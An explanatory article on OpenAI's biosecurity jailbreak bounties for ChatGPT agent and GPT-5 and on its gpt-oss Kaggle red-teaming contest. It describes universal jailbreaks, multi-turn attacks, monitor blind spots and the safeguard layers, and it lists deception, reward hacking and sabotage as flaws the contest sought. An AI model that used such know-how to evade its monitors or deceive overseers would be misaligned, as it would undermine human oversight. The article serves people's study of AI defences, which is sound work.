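# OpenAI's 2025 biosecurity bug bounties and its gpt-oss red-teaming contest on Kaggle

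## What were OpenAI's three challenges of 2025, and what did each one test?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI offered outsiders money to find flaws in three of its newest AI systems. Two of the offers were bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws that meet published conditions. One covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The other covered GPT-5, the general-purpose system that OpenAI released three weeks after the agent. The remaining offer was a public contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science and AI competitions, with $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that anyone can download. All three are examples of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.

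The bounties tested whether a service with all its protections running would provide dangerous biological or chemical information. On Kaggle, OpenAI asked for any previously unreported flaw in the model itself, outside any service. For example, a case of gpt-oss-20b lying about its own work could qualify for the Kaggle contest but not for the bounties.

### The three challenges

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for applications on 17 July 2025, the day ChatGPT agent came out. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer a whole set of questions its developer's rules forbid it to answer. The jailbreak had to work on ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat (a new conversation with no earlier messages). The top prize was $25,000. Only people OpenAI invited, or whose applications it accepted, could take part.

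OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the format for GPT‑5, with ten questions and the same top prize. OpenAI added a written condition that the jailbreak must not set off moderation, the automated monitoring that flags or blocks a conversation separately from the model's own refusal. OpenAI used the format again in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026 and has five questions instead of ten.

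The Kaggle contest began on 5 August, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that the smaller model runs on most laptops with 16 GB of memory, so entrants could attack it at home without an OpenAI account. Each team could submit up to five findings, each documenting one flaw. OpenAI's suggested topics included reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut without doing the task), deception, hidden motivations, sabotage, tool misuse and data leaks. Findings had to be new. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes the prize pool as a reward for "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before.

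| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and announces the agent bounty |
| 29 July | Testing begins in the agent bounty |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases the gpt-oss models; the Kaggle contest opens |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 25 August to 15 September | Applications for the GPT-5 bounty |
| 26 August | Deadline for Kaggle submissions |
| 16 September | Testing begins in the GPT-5 bounty |

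Testing in all three challenges started only once the model was public. Bounty testers began work on ChatGPT agent twelve days after its release and on GPT-5 forty days after, and Kaggle entrants received gpt-oss-20b when the public did. The results therefore came too late to inform the decision to release each model, but they could still inform repairs and decisions about later models.

### The Preparedness Framework and the High level

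The biology bounties exist because of a classification that OpenAI made under its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework, whose second version dates from 15 April, sets out how OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards they require. Safeguards are measures that stop misuse of a deployed model. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

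Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High capability if it gives "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so information that a web search already supplied that year does not count against the model. A model reaches Critical, the higher threshold, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering process without a human.

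A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards would be. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards suffice. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, which is partly why tests by outsiders attract interest.

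In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. A month later, ChatGPT agent became the first release it treated as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on safety tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, explains why. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It applied the High level as a precaution because earlier models had already been close to that level and the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that gains that look minor on their own will eventually add up to a model that reaches the High level, and that a company that waits for proof at every step may notice too late.

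OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label, with slightly different reasoning. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reports no definitive evidence and places the model "on the cusp", but this time the main reason it gives is to prepare the organisation for later updates that might be more capable.

OpenAI treated both products as High as a precaution and did not claim to have measured the capability. The bounties did not measure it either. A tester who got all ten answers would have proved that the safeguards could fail, but it would take other kinds of experiment to find out whether those answers would have brought a real novice any closer to a weapon.

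### The layers of safeguards around ChatGPT

OpenAI's two system cards describe nearly the same defence for both products, starting with how the models were trained. OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes: help with weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk "dual use" biology, meaning practical help that could serve a vaccine or a weapon; and low-risk general explanation. It then trained the models to refuse every request for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use work. For GPT-5 it added a method it calls safe-completions, which focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the intention behind the question. Older refusal training taught a model to help fully with requests it judged allowed and decline the rest. That works badly in biology, because a student and an attacker can ask the same question, and a general answer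 may be harmless when a detailed one is not.

Two automated monitors screen the model's conversations. The first, a fast classifier, checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second, slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, classifies the biological content of the response to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI states in the agent card that both monitors run on all of the agent's traffic and scan the user's messages, the calls to outside tools and the final output. Even if an attacker persuades the model to answer, the monitors may therefore still block the response.

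OpenAI also watches accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for users who are trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI bans them. It takes steps against people who come back under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. This layer acts more slowly than the monitors. If a user gets past the other layers, it is meant to catch them before they use the model's help to cause harm.

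OpenAI also has a team that takes in reports of jailbreaks, checks that it can reproduce them and fixes the vulnerability, sometimes by retraining the model. The reports come from social media, OpenAI's own traffic and the bug bounty. The bounty is therefore part of the defence as well as a test of the other parts, because it helps OpenAI learn of vulnerabilities early.

GPT-5 brought two complications. First, outside developers can build it into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which OpenAI had never before allowed for a model it treated as High. A single developer's account may serve thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot tell apart. OpenAI therefore added a field where developers can pass along an identifier for each user, and it reserved the right to withdraw access from developers who decline to use the field after repeated harmful requests. Second, GPT-5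 is several models under one name, with a router that sends each question to a quick model or a slower reasoning model. The High label applies to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI describes the monitors as covering that model and its smaller version. The bounty announcement gives the scope simply as "GPT‑5 only".

### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

Large language models sometimes answer questions they should refuse, and no developer expects to bring that rate to zero. OpenAI worries about universal jailbreaks because of how it expects an attack to unfold. Working with outside biosecurity experts, it mapped the stages a person would have to complete to turn a known virus into a weapon, and concluded that the person would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. One leaked answer would get them past one obstacle. Without a universal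 jailbreak, they would need a new trick for the next, and each failed attempt would be another chance for the monitors to flag the account and for a reviewer to close it.

With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does the hard work only once and can then ask every question. A skilled person can also post the jailbreak for people who could never have found it themselves. OpenAI writes in both system cards that preventing universal jailbreaks has been its core focus, but concedes that someone may discover an unknown one after release. It accepts that risk on the grounds that discovery will be difficult, that people who try may lose their accounts, and that the bounty and the repair team should let it respond to jailbreaks that become public.

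OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has also focused on universal jailbreaks. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents a defence against them that uses one classifier on the model's inputs and another on its outputs. This is similar enough to OpenAI's monitors to suggest that the two companies see the problem in much the same way.

The argument has a gap, though. OpenAI's agent card lists among the remaining risks that a patient user might not need a jailbreak if they can ask for slightly more detail each time or combine answers that are harmless individually. The bounty does not test this risk, because it pays for a single prompt that clears ten questions. OpenAI judged the risk to be low, based on a pre-release experiment with novices.

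### What remains when someone downloads the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and alter them. Heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* explains that this lets third parties run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot recall the model.

Most of the layers above operate on OpenAI's own servers, so they don't cover copies of gpt-oss that people run themselves. Someone running gpt-oss-20b on a laptop is not checked by OpenAI's monitors or human reviewers, and has no account for OpenAI to close. If a researcher finds a jailbreak, OpenAI can publish a better model but cannot patch the copies already in circulation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, determined attackers could retrain the models to get round refusals or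 to do harm directly, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that want ChatGPT's protections may have to build them themselves. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because a system card also describes the service around a model, and other people build the services around gpt-oss.

Two protections are built into the released weights. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the gpt-oss models' training data, and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. An attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. Filtering should be harder to undo, because the attacker has to supply knowledge that the model never had, though nothing prevents them from trying. OpenAI argued that it could release the models anyway because the larger one did not reach High capability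 in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model as capable as possible at a harmful task.

A biology bounty on gpt-oss-20b would therefore have made little sense, because it would have paid people to find a way around a barrier that a determined attacker can remove. By contrast, the flaws that OpenAI listed for Kaggle, such as a tendency to deceive or to cheat at tasks, are in the weights themselves. They affect every business and hobbyist who builds on the model in good faith, and most of these developers have no monitors to catch such behavior.

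## What counted as success in the two biosecurity bounties?

Both bounties offered $25,000 to the first tester whose single prompt got the model to answer all ten safety questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's published rules for each bounty are less than a page long and leave some key terms undefined, including what it means to "successfully answer" a question.

### The prizes and their conditions

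The one-prompt condition meant that testers could not use different tricks for different questions. OpenAI did not say whether testers could read the ten questions before writing their prompt. If they could, a winner might have tailored the prompt to those ten, and it might fail on other questions.

The clean chat condition excluded attacks that gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a later model, describes testing with automated attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. An attack like that might not have qualified for the bounty's top prize, even if it had worked on all ten questions.

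The wording also doesn't specify whether the tester asked all ten questions in one conversation or opened a clean chat for each. Unlike separate chats, a single conversation would expose the model and the monitors to the earlier questions, and one refusal could affect everything after it.

OpenAI offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. OpenAI's application page, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), lists a range of awards starting at $0, so a partial win might earn nothing.

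Both fixed prizes went only to whoever came first. Under the published terms, a tester who came second with a different but equally effective jailbreak was not entitled to any money, although OpenAI would presumably have wanted to know about it. Apart from discretionary awards, OpenAI had committed to paying at most $35,000 in each bounty.

### The moderation condition

The two sets of rules are nearly word for word the same, apart from the model and the dates. OpenAI made only one change to the challenge itself: for GPT-5, the answers had to come "without prompting moderation". Testers therefore had to avoid triggering the monitors as well as get past the model's refusals. This made the target the whole safeguard system, or at least the parts that work during a conversation.

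OpenAI did not say on the agent page how it would treat flagged answers. Part of the condition may have applied anyway, because a tester never sees a response that a monitor blocks, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have counted it as an answer. The two sets of rules would differ most over a response that a monitor flagged but still let through, perhaps for someone to review later. Such a response might have counted for ChatGPT agent but would not have counted for GPT-5. OpenAI may also have applied the condition from the start and only written it down in September.

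OpenAI later tested several models on a fixed set of attack prompts with the production safeguards switched off, and reported the results in the Astra card. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, resisted only 5.8% of the attacks that sought high-risk biological help, while Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI built these attacks to beat earlier models, so the low figure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that a prize for beating the refusals alone would have been much easier to win on some models than a prize for beating the whole system.

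SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, between versions of one model with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. On one set of hazardous requests, an early version without the system's biological classifiers rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task even without the classifiers. A tester could therefore have easily got past the early version's own refusals on that task and still got nothing from the finished product.

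### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI had good reason to keep the questions secret, since a list of the biological questions that worry it most could help an attacker. OpenAI did not explain the secrecy in the bounty rules, but it says in the Astra card that it withholds the details of its biological threat scenarios because they may be hazardous.

That is a much weaker reason for withholding the grading standard. OpenAI did not say who judged the answers or how complete they had to be, though it could have done so without revealing any biology.

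Accuracy is the biggest gap in the 2025 rules. A model can answer a forbidden question fluently and get it wrong, and a jailbreak can itself make the model less competent. OpenAI accounted for this when private red-teaming companies tested GPT-6 Astra, judging a jailbreak's severity first by how much prohibited content it unlocked and then by how much it reduced the model's abilities. The 2025 rules don't show whether the bounty's graders did anything similar, so it is unclear whether ten confident but useless answers could have won the $25,000.

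The published rules also set no minimum success rate, so it is unclear whether a prompt that worked once in fifty tries could win. OpenAI (2026) did set one for some attacks in the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March 2026. An attack in which text from a third party hijacks someone's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. That programme excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI directs researchers to its occasional private campaigns, such as those on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

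OpenAI also did not publish a limit on the number of attempts or say whether it could ban testers' accounts. Applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account, and OpenAI gave those it accepted access to a separate bounty platform. The separate platform might mean that OpenAI's usual enforcement did not apply, but this is unclear from the rules.

Whether bans applied to testers affects what the bounty tested. If they did, every clumsy attempt risked a ban, much as it would for a real attacker. If OpenAI suspended them, testers could try far more prompts, which would test the model and the monitors harder but wouldn't test the bans. OpenAI has suspended some enforcement for testers elsewhere. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so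 that the institute could examine parts of the system separately.

### The arithmetic of ten out of ten

A prompt that works on most questions can still be unlikely to pass an all-or-nothing test. If it gets an answer to each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of clearing all ten in one pass is p¹⁰. For five questions, the number OpenAI used in 2026, it is p⁵.

| Chance of an answer to each question | Average number answered out of ten | Chance of clearing all ten | Chance of clearing all five |
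| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 95% |

A prompt that works on each question 90% of the time would clear at least eight of the ten in 93% of passes, but it would miss the top prize in about two passes out of three. For an even chance of clearing all ten, it would need to work on each question about 93% of the time.

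Real questions are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of clearing all ten. Some questions are probably also harder than others. A prompt that works 99% of the time on nine questions but only 9% of the time on the last still averages 90%, yet its chance of clearing all ten falls to 8%. OpenAI called the test a "ten-level" challenge, which may mean the questions got harder, though it didn't explain the phrase.

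However, the model's refusals may have a common cause. A prompt that gets the model to treat one forbidden question as harmless may well do the same for the others. In the extreme case, the prompt works on all ten questions or none, so a 90% success rate on each question gives a 90% chance of clearing all ten. One would expect a universal jailbreak to behave this way, so assuming independence probably underestimates a very good jailbreak's chance of success, though it overestimates the chance for a prompt that keeps failing on one question.

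The same reasoning applies to the monitors. A monitor's mistakes are not random, and if it misreads one kind of answer, it may misread that kind every time. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside commentary on that product's safeguards, notes that OpenAI reported a score of 84% for its monitor on one test set. If a monitor caught 84% of harmful answers and missed the rest purely at random, the chance of ten harmful answers all getting past it would be about one in 90 million. To win the GPT-5 bounty, a tester therefore more or less had to find a consistent blind spot.

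Retries can matter even more than the number of questions. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. If the questions are independent, the prompt that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect pass. Repeating the whole test raises the chance of at least one perfect pass to 72% after three passes and 88% after five. The prompt that works half the time gains much less, with only a 9% chance of at least one perfect pass after a hundred.

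If the tester can retry each question separately and keep the successes, the prompt that works half the time has a 73% chance of collecting all ten answers with five tries per question. Without such retries, it has very little chance. OpenAI did not publish its rule on this.

Retries help only when the failures are random. If the model refuses the seventh question every time, the tester needs a better prompt. Each retry also gives the monitors another chance to flag the tester. Under the GPT-5 rules, it is unclear whether a flag on an earlier attempt would disqualify a later, clean one.

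A tester could therefore extract a lot of forbidden information with one prompt and still miss the top prize. If that prompt reliably got answers to nine of the ten questions and a different prompt got an answer to the last one, the tester could claim the $10,000 prize, provided no other team had already won it. If no prompt worked on the last question, any payment was up to OpenAI.

OpenAI's own robustness tests hold the model to a much stricter standard than the bounty does. In the Astra card's tests with automated attackers, OpenAI allows a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that leaked nine answers out of ten would fail that kind of test, but those nine leaks would not be enough to win the bounty's top prize.

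### How the rules changed in 2026

The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 became a continuing programme in July.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5, September 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Continuing programme, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6 onward |
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology | Number not published |
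| Published moderation condition | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | None listed | None listed |

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI halved the number of questions and dropped chemistry from their description. If the questions were equally hard, having fewer of them would make the top prize easier to win. A prompt that works 90% of the time on each question would have a 59% chance of winning, up from 35%. But OpenAI may have chosen harder questions, or combined several old ones into one. It gave no reason for the change.

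OpenAI also limited the test to Codex Desktop, the desktop version of its coding agent. Its safeguards can differ between products, so a jailbreak's success or failure there might not carry over to ChatGPT or other products. In the Astra card, for instance, OpenAI says its thresholds for acting against accounts vary by product. It did not explain why it chose Codex for the biology test.

OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. A team that cleared all five questions that way could still ask for a discretionary award, but there was no longer a published sum. This fits OpenAI's focus on universal jailbreaks, but it makes the published rewards less informative about attackers willing to use a different trick for each question.

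According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing on GPT-5.5 was due to run from 28 April to 27 July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

The July announcement is vaguer than the earlier rules. OpenAI refers to a "predefined" biosafety challenge without giving the number of questions, and it does not repeat the conditions about a clean chat and moderation. It offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, without the word "first". Several testers may each be able to earn the full amount, or OpenAI may have left that detail for the people it accepts.

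OpenAI gave the same general reason for the programme as in 2025, which is that it wants to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable in biology. It gave no specific reason for doubling the reward. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* says the company aims to continuously find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. That aim is plausible, but it isn't in OpenAI's announcement, and it would explain a permanent programme better than it would explain a higher reward. OpenAI may have found that jailbreaks had become harder to discover, or it may have wanted more people to try. Public evidence is insufficient to choose between these explanations.

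In November 2026 OpenAI also raised the rewards in its separate security bug bounty, which covers vulnerabilities in its software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that, before bonuses, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak falls between the two. The security programme also pays more for high-quality reports, whereas the biology programme has no published scale of rewards for partial success.

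It is unclear which models the biology programme covers now. In July, OpenAI described it as starting with GPT-5.6 "and going forward", but said in the same announcement that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July. At the end of October, the announcement from OpenAI (2026) still listed no later model, although GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. OpenAI had promised to tell accepted testers about any change of scope, so they may already be working on newer models without any public notice.

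## Who could take part in the bounties, and what is known of the results?

OpenAI chose the testers for both bounties and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its bounty announcements and its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the latest of which is from July 2026, contain no results for either bounty, including whether anyone won or how many people tried.

### How OpenAI chose the testers

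OpenAI invited people from what it called a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers. It also took applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so someone who knew little biology could apply. OpenAI did not explain how it compiled the list, how many places there were, or how it would choose between applicants.

OpenAI asked applicants for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Applicants and their collaborators also needed existing ChatGPT accounts. Applicants had to plan their attack without seeing the ten questions, which was reasonable because a universal jailbreak should work on most forbidden questions. But they also had to describe their idea to OpenAI before they knew whether they would get a chance to earn anything from it.

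Applicants had little time to apply. For ChatGPT agent, the deadline was 29 July, twelve days after the announcement and the same day that testing began. For GPT-5, OpenAI opened the application form on 25 August but dated its announcement 5 September, so anyone who learned of the bounty from the announcement had ten days. OpenAI gave no end date for testing in either bounty, so it is unclear when they closed.

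OpenAI made entry somewhat easier in 2026. It told applicants for the GPT-5.5 bounty that if they missed the first cohort, it might accept them into a later one. The continuing programme takes rolling applications, and OpenAI now asks only for a name, an affiliation and experience, with no mention of a plan.

OpenAI hasn't said why it vets testers, but some reasons are easy to guess. A successful tester ends up with dangerous biological information, so OpenAI would want to know who they are. Vetting also helps OpenAI tell a test from a real attack, since the two can look the same in its logs.

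The drawback is that fewer people get to test the safeguards. A talented jailbreaker may have no affiliation or track record to put on the form. They could still attack ChatGPT as an ordinary user, but they could not win a prize and might lose their account.

### What the testers had to keep secret

The NDA covers all prompts, completions (the model's replies), findings and communications. OpenAI used the same wording for the ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties. The announcements do not include the agreement or specify how long it lasts, whether it has exceptions, or whether testers may reveal that they took part.

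"Communications" presumably includes the messages in which OpenAI accepts or rejects a tester's claim. If so, a tester who thought OpenAI had wrongly failed an answer could not say so publicly. Such disputes are plausible because the published rules don't define a successful answer.

The agreement also applies to testers who earn nothing, including anyone who finds a universal jailbreak after the prize has gone.

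The published terms restrict what testers can reveal, but they do not prevent OpenAI from releasing totals, such as the number of testers or the amount it paid them.

### Where results might have appeared

OpenAI's original announcement of the ChatGPT agent bounty still had no results in July 2026, about a year after testing began, and its GPT-5 bounty announcement had none in June.

When OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it said the two private campaigns covered "Biorisk content issues in ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5". This phrase describes the subject of the campaigns and does not mean that testers found issues.

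OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026, briefly describes that model's biology bounty. The bounty's stated purpose is to find out whether a "reproducible, universal jailbreak" can override the safeguards after release, so that OpenAI can quickly fix the problem. The card gives no results from the 2025 bounties.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, the same day it announced the continuing programme. The card's table of contents lists sections on automated red teaming, private red-teaming organisations and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but none on the bounty. The programme announcement includes no results from earlier rounds.

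In its later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These may or may not include some from the bounties.

Results could still have appeared elsewhere, such as in the system cards for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra, or in a post by a tester.

### What the silence could mean

Perhaps nobody got answers to all ten questions, or perhaps somebody did and OpenAI paid them, fixed the flaw and kept the result confidential. Testers may have got answers to some of the questions and received small discretionary awards. Very few people may also have taken part, in which case the bounties tested little.

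If two hundred skilled people had spent months on the problem and failed, that would be good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but a dozen people failing over a weekend would be very little evidence of that.

The changes OpenAI made to the bounty in 2026 don't show whether anyone won in 2025. OpenAI might have halved the number of questions and later doubled the top reward because nobody had won. But a win would also have given it a reason to continue, by showing that bounties find real flaws.

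If a later model resists more jailbreaks, that is also not evidence that a bounty tester found one, because OpenAI changes its training and monitors for many reasons.

### What Anthropic published about its challenges

Anthropic has run two similar challenges to test its classifier defence against universal jailbreaks, and published the results of both in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

The earlier challenge is more like OpenAI's bounties. Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype of the defence, which was protecting its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, or about 16 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak. The result is less impressive because, as Anthropic disclosed,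 the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run.

The second challenge was a public demonstration of the defence from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

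Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak to be universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to adapt it to pass some of the questions. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet Anthropic's criteria for being universal.

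Anthropic owed $30,000 under its announced rules but paid $55,000, because it chose to reward the two participants who had cleared every level without qualifying for a prize. Under the published terms of OpenAI's bounties, people in that position could receive only a discretionary award.

| | Anthropic's invited bounty | Anthropic's public demonstration | OpenAI's two bounties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
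| Questions | Ten | Eight | Ten in each |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 in each |
| Participants | 183 | 339 | No figure in the announcements |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 | No figure in the announcements |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | No figure in the announcements |

Anthropic posted the results of the demonstration three days after it ended and named the winners five days after that. HackerOne, which worked with Anthropic on the challenge, gives the same totals in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* and quotes one of the winners, Salia Asanova, on what she learned.

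Anthropic also published its grading errors. An automated grader based on Claude compared each answer with the output of an internal model without safeguards to decide whether the answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. It also regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. An error like this could decide who wins an all-or-nothing challenge. If OpenAI's graders made similar mistakes, the NDA would probably stop testers from discussing them.

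The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its testers were attacking products already in public use. Anthropic was testing a defence it had not yet added to its products, so it could admit to a jailbreak without endangering a live service.

Anthropic's demonstration also made success easier than it would be in a real attack. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could update the defence and investigate users who kept setting off the classifiers.

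These differences are good reasons for OpenAI to be more careful about describing a successful attack, but they don't explain why it would withhold the number of people who tried.

### What could OpenAI safely publish?

There is a strong case for keeping the jailbreaks secret, since anyone could copy a working prompt. The model's answers are also hazardous, and remain so after OpenAI blocks the prompt.

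An old jailbreak can also remain useful after a fix, because attackers could adapt it to a newer model or another company's model. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that many of its regular red-teamers build up their attack techniques over time. Attackers could presumably build up theirs from published jailbreaks.

Even announcing that somebody had won could help attackers slightly, because they would learn that there was a flaw to find. OpenAI could reduce this risk by fixing the flaw before announcing the win.

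However, these arguments don't justify withholding everything that the NDA covers. OpenAI describes the bounty as part of how it finds and repairs jailbreaks, but without figures, outsiders have to take its word that the bounty contributes much. OpenAI also hasn't publicly committed to reporting results, which makes this worse because it could publish only the flattering ones. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but it could have prevented the doubt by promising in advance to report the results by a certain date.

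Secrecy may also deter some of the researchers OpenAI would most like to attract. Researchers often rely on publications to advance their careers, and a tester who doesn't win gets neither money nor a publication. Secrecy also prevents other AI developers from checking whether the same attack works on their models. OpenAI could partly address these problems by letting testers publish a general account after it had repaired the flaw and removed hazardous details.

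OpenAI already publishes comparable facts about other tests. It has described how the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly probed its safeguards around the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that persistent experts could get forbidden biological help from the model itself, but that a monitor identified the most serious jailbreaks and the final safeguards blocked the verified ones. It also reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, and that OpenAI then updated those safeguards.

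In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI even publishes a measured weakness in its biological safeguards. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult biology test, so it missed about one in twenty. The number of people who entered a bounty seems unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than this result.

According to the same card, an automated search found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. OpenAI published both numbers without publishing the jailbreak, and could report fixes for flaws found by bounty testers in the same way.

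Biology results would be especially useful because OpenAI's two cards contain less detail on biology jailbreaks than on cybersecurity ones. For example, the GPT-5.5 card doesn't give the number of experts who tested the biological safeguards or the hours they spent. SecureBio tested early versions of the model but did not systematically check whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. It said it was therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. Figures from the bounties would give outsiders some evidence about this, though they would not remove the uncertainty.

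OpenAI could probably release the number of applicants, the number of active testers, the hours they spent, the dates of testing and its general grading standard without delay, because none of this describes an attack.

After repairing any flaws, OpenAI could also disclose whether anyone had won, how much it had paid and the most questions that any single prompt had succeeded on. As long as the questions stayed secret, an attacker could not learn from that last figure which biological topics the safeguards handled badly.

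It is harder to say whether OpenAI should disclose the general type of attack. Anthropic published four broad categories of successful techniques, but OpenAI has more reason to withhold this information because its testers were attacking a live product. The questions, the working prompts and the model's answers should stay confidential even after OpenAI fixes the flaw.

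## What evidence did OpenAI use when it released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5?

OpenAI relied on tests that it and outside organisations ran before each release. Each bounty began after the model it covered was public, so its results could not inform that model's release.

The agent bounty could have affected the decision on GPT-5. Its testers started nine days before GPT-5 came out, and the two products share their biology monitors, so a jailbreak of one might well have mattered for the other. OpenAI reports no such finding from the bounty in the GPT-5 card.

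### What OpenAI had to show before release

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI divides the evidence for releasing a model with High capability between two internal documents. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report covers the ways someone could use the product to cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to release the model.

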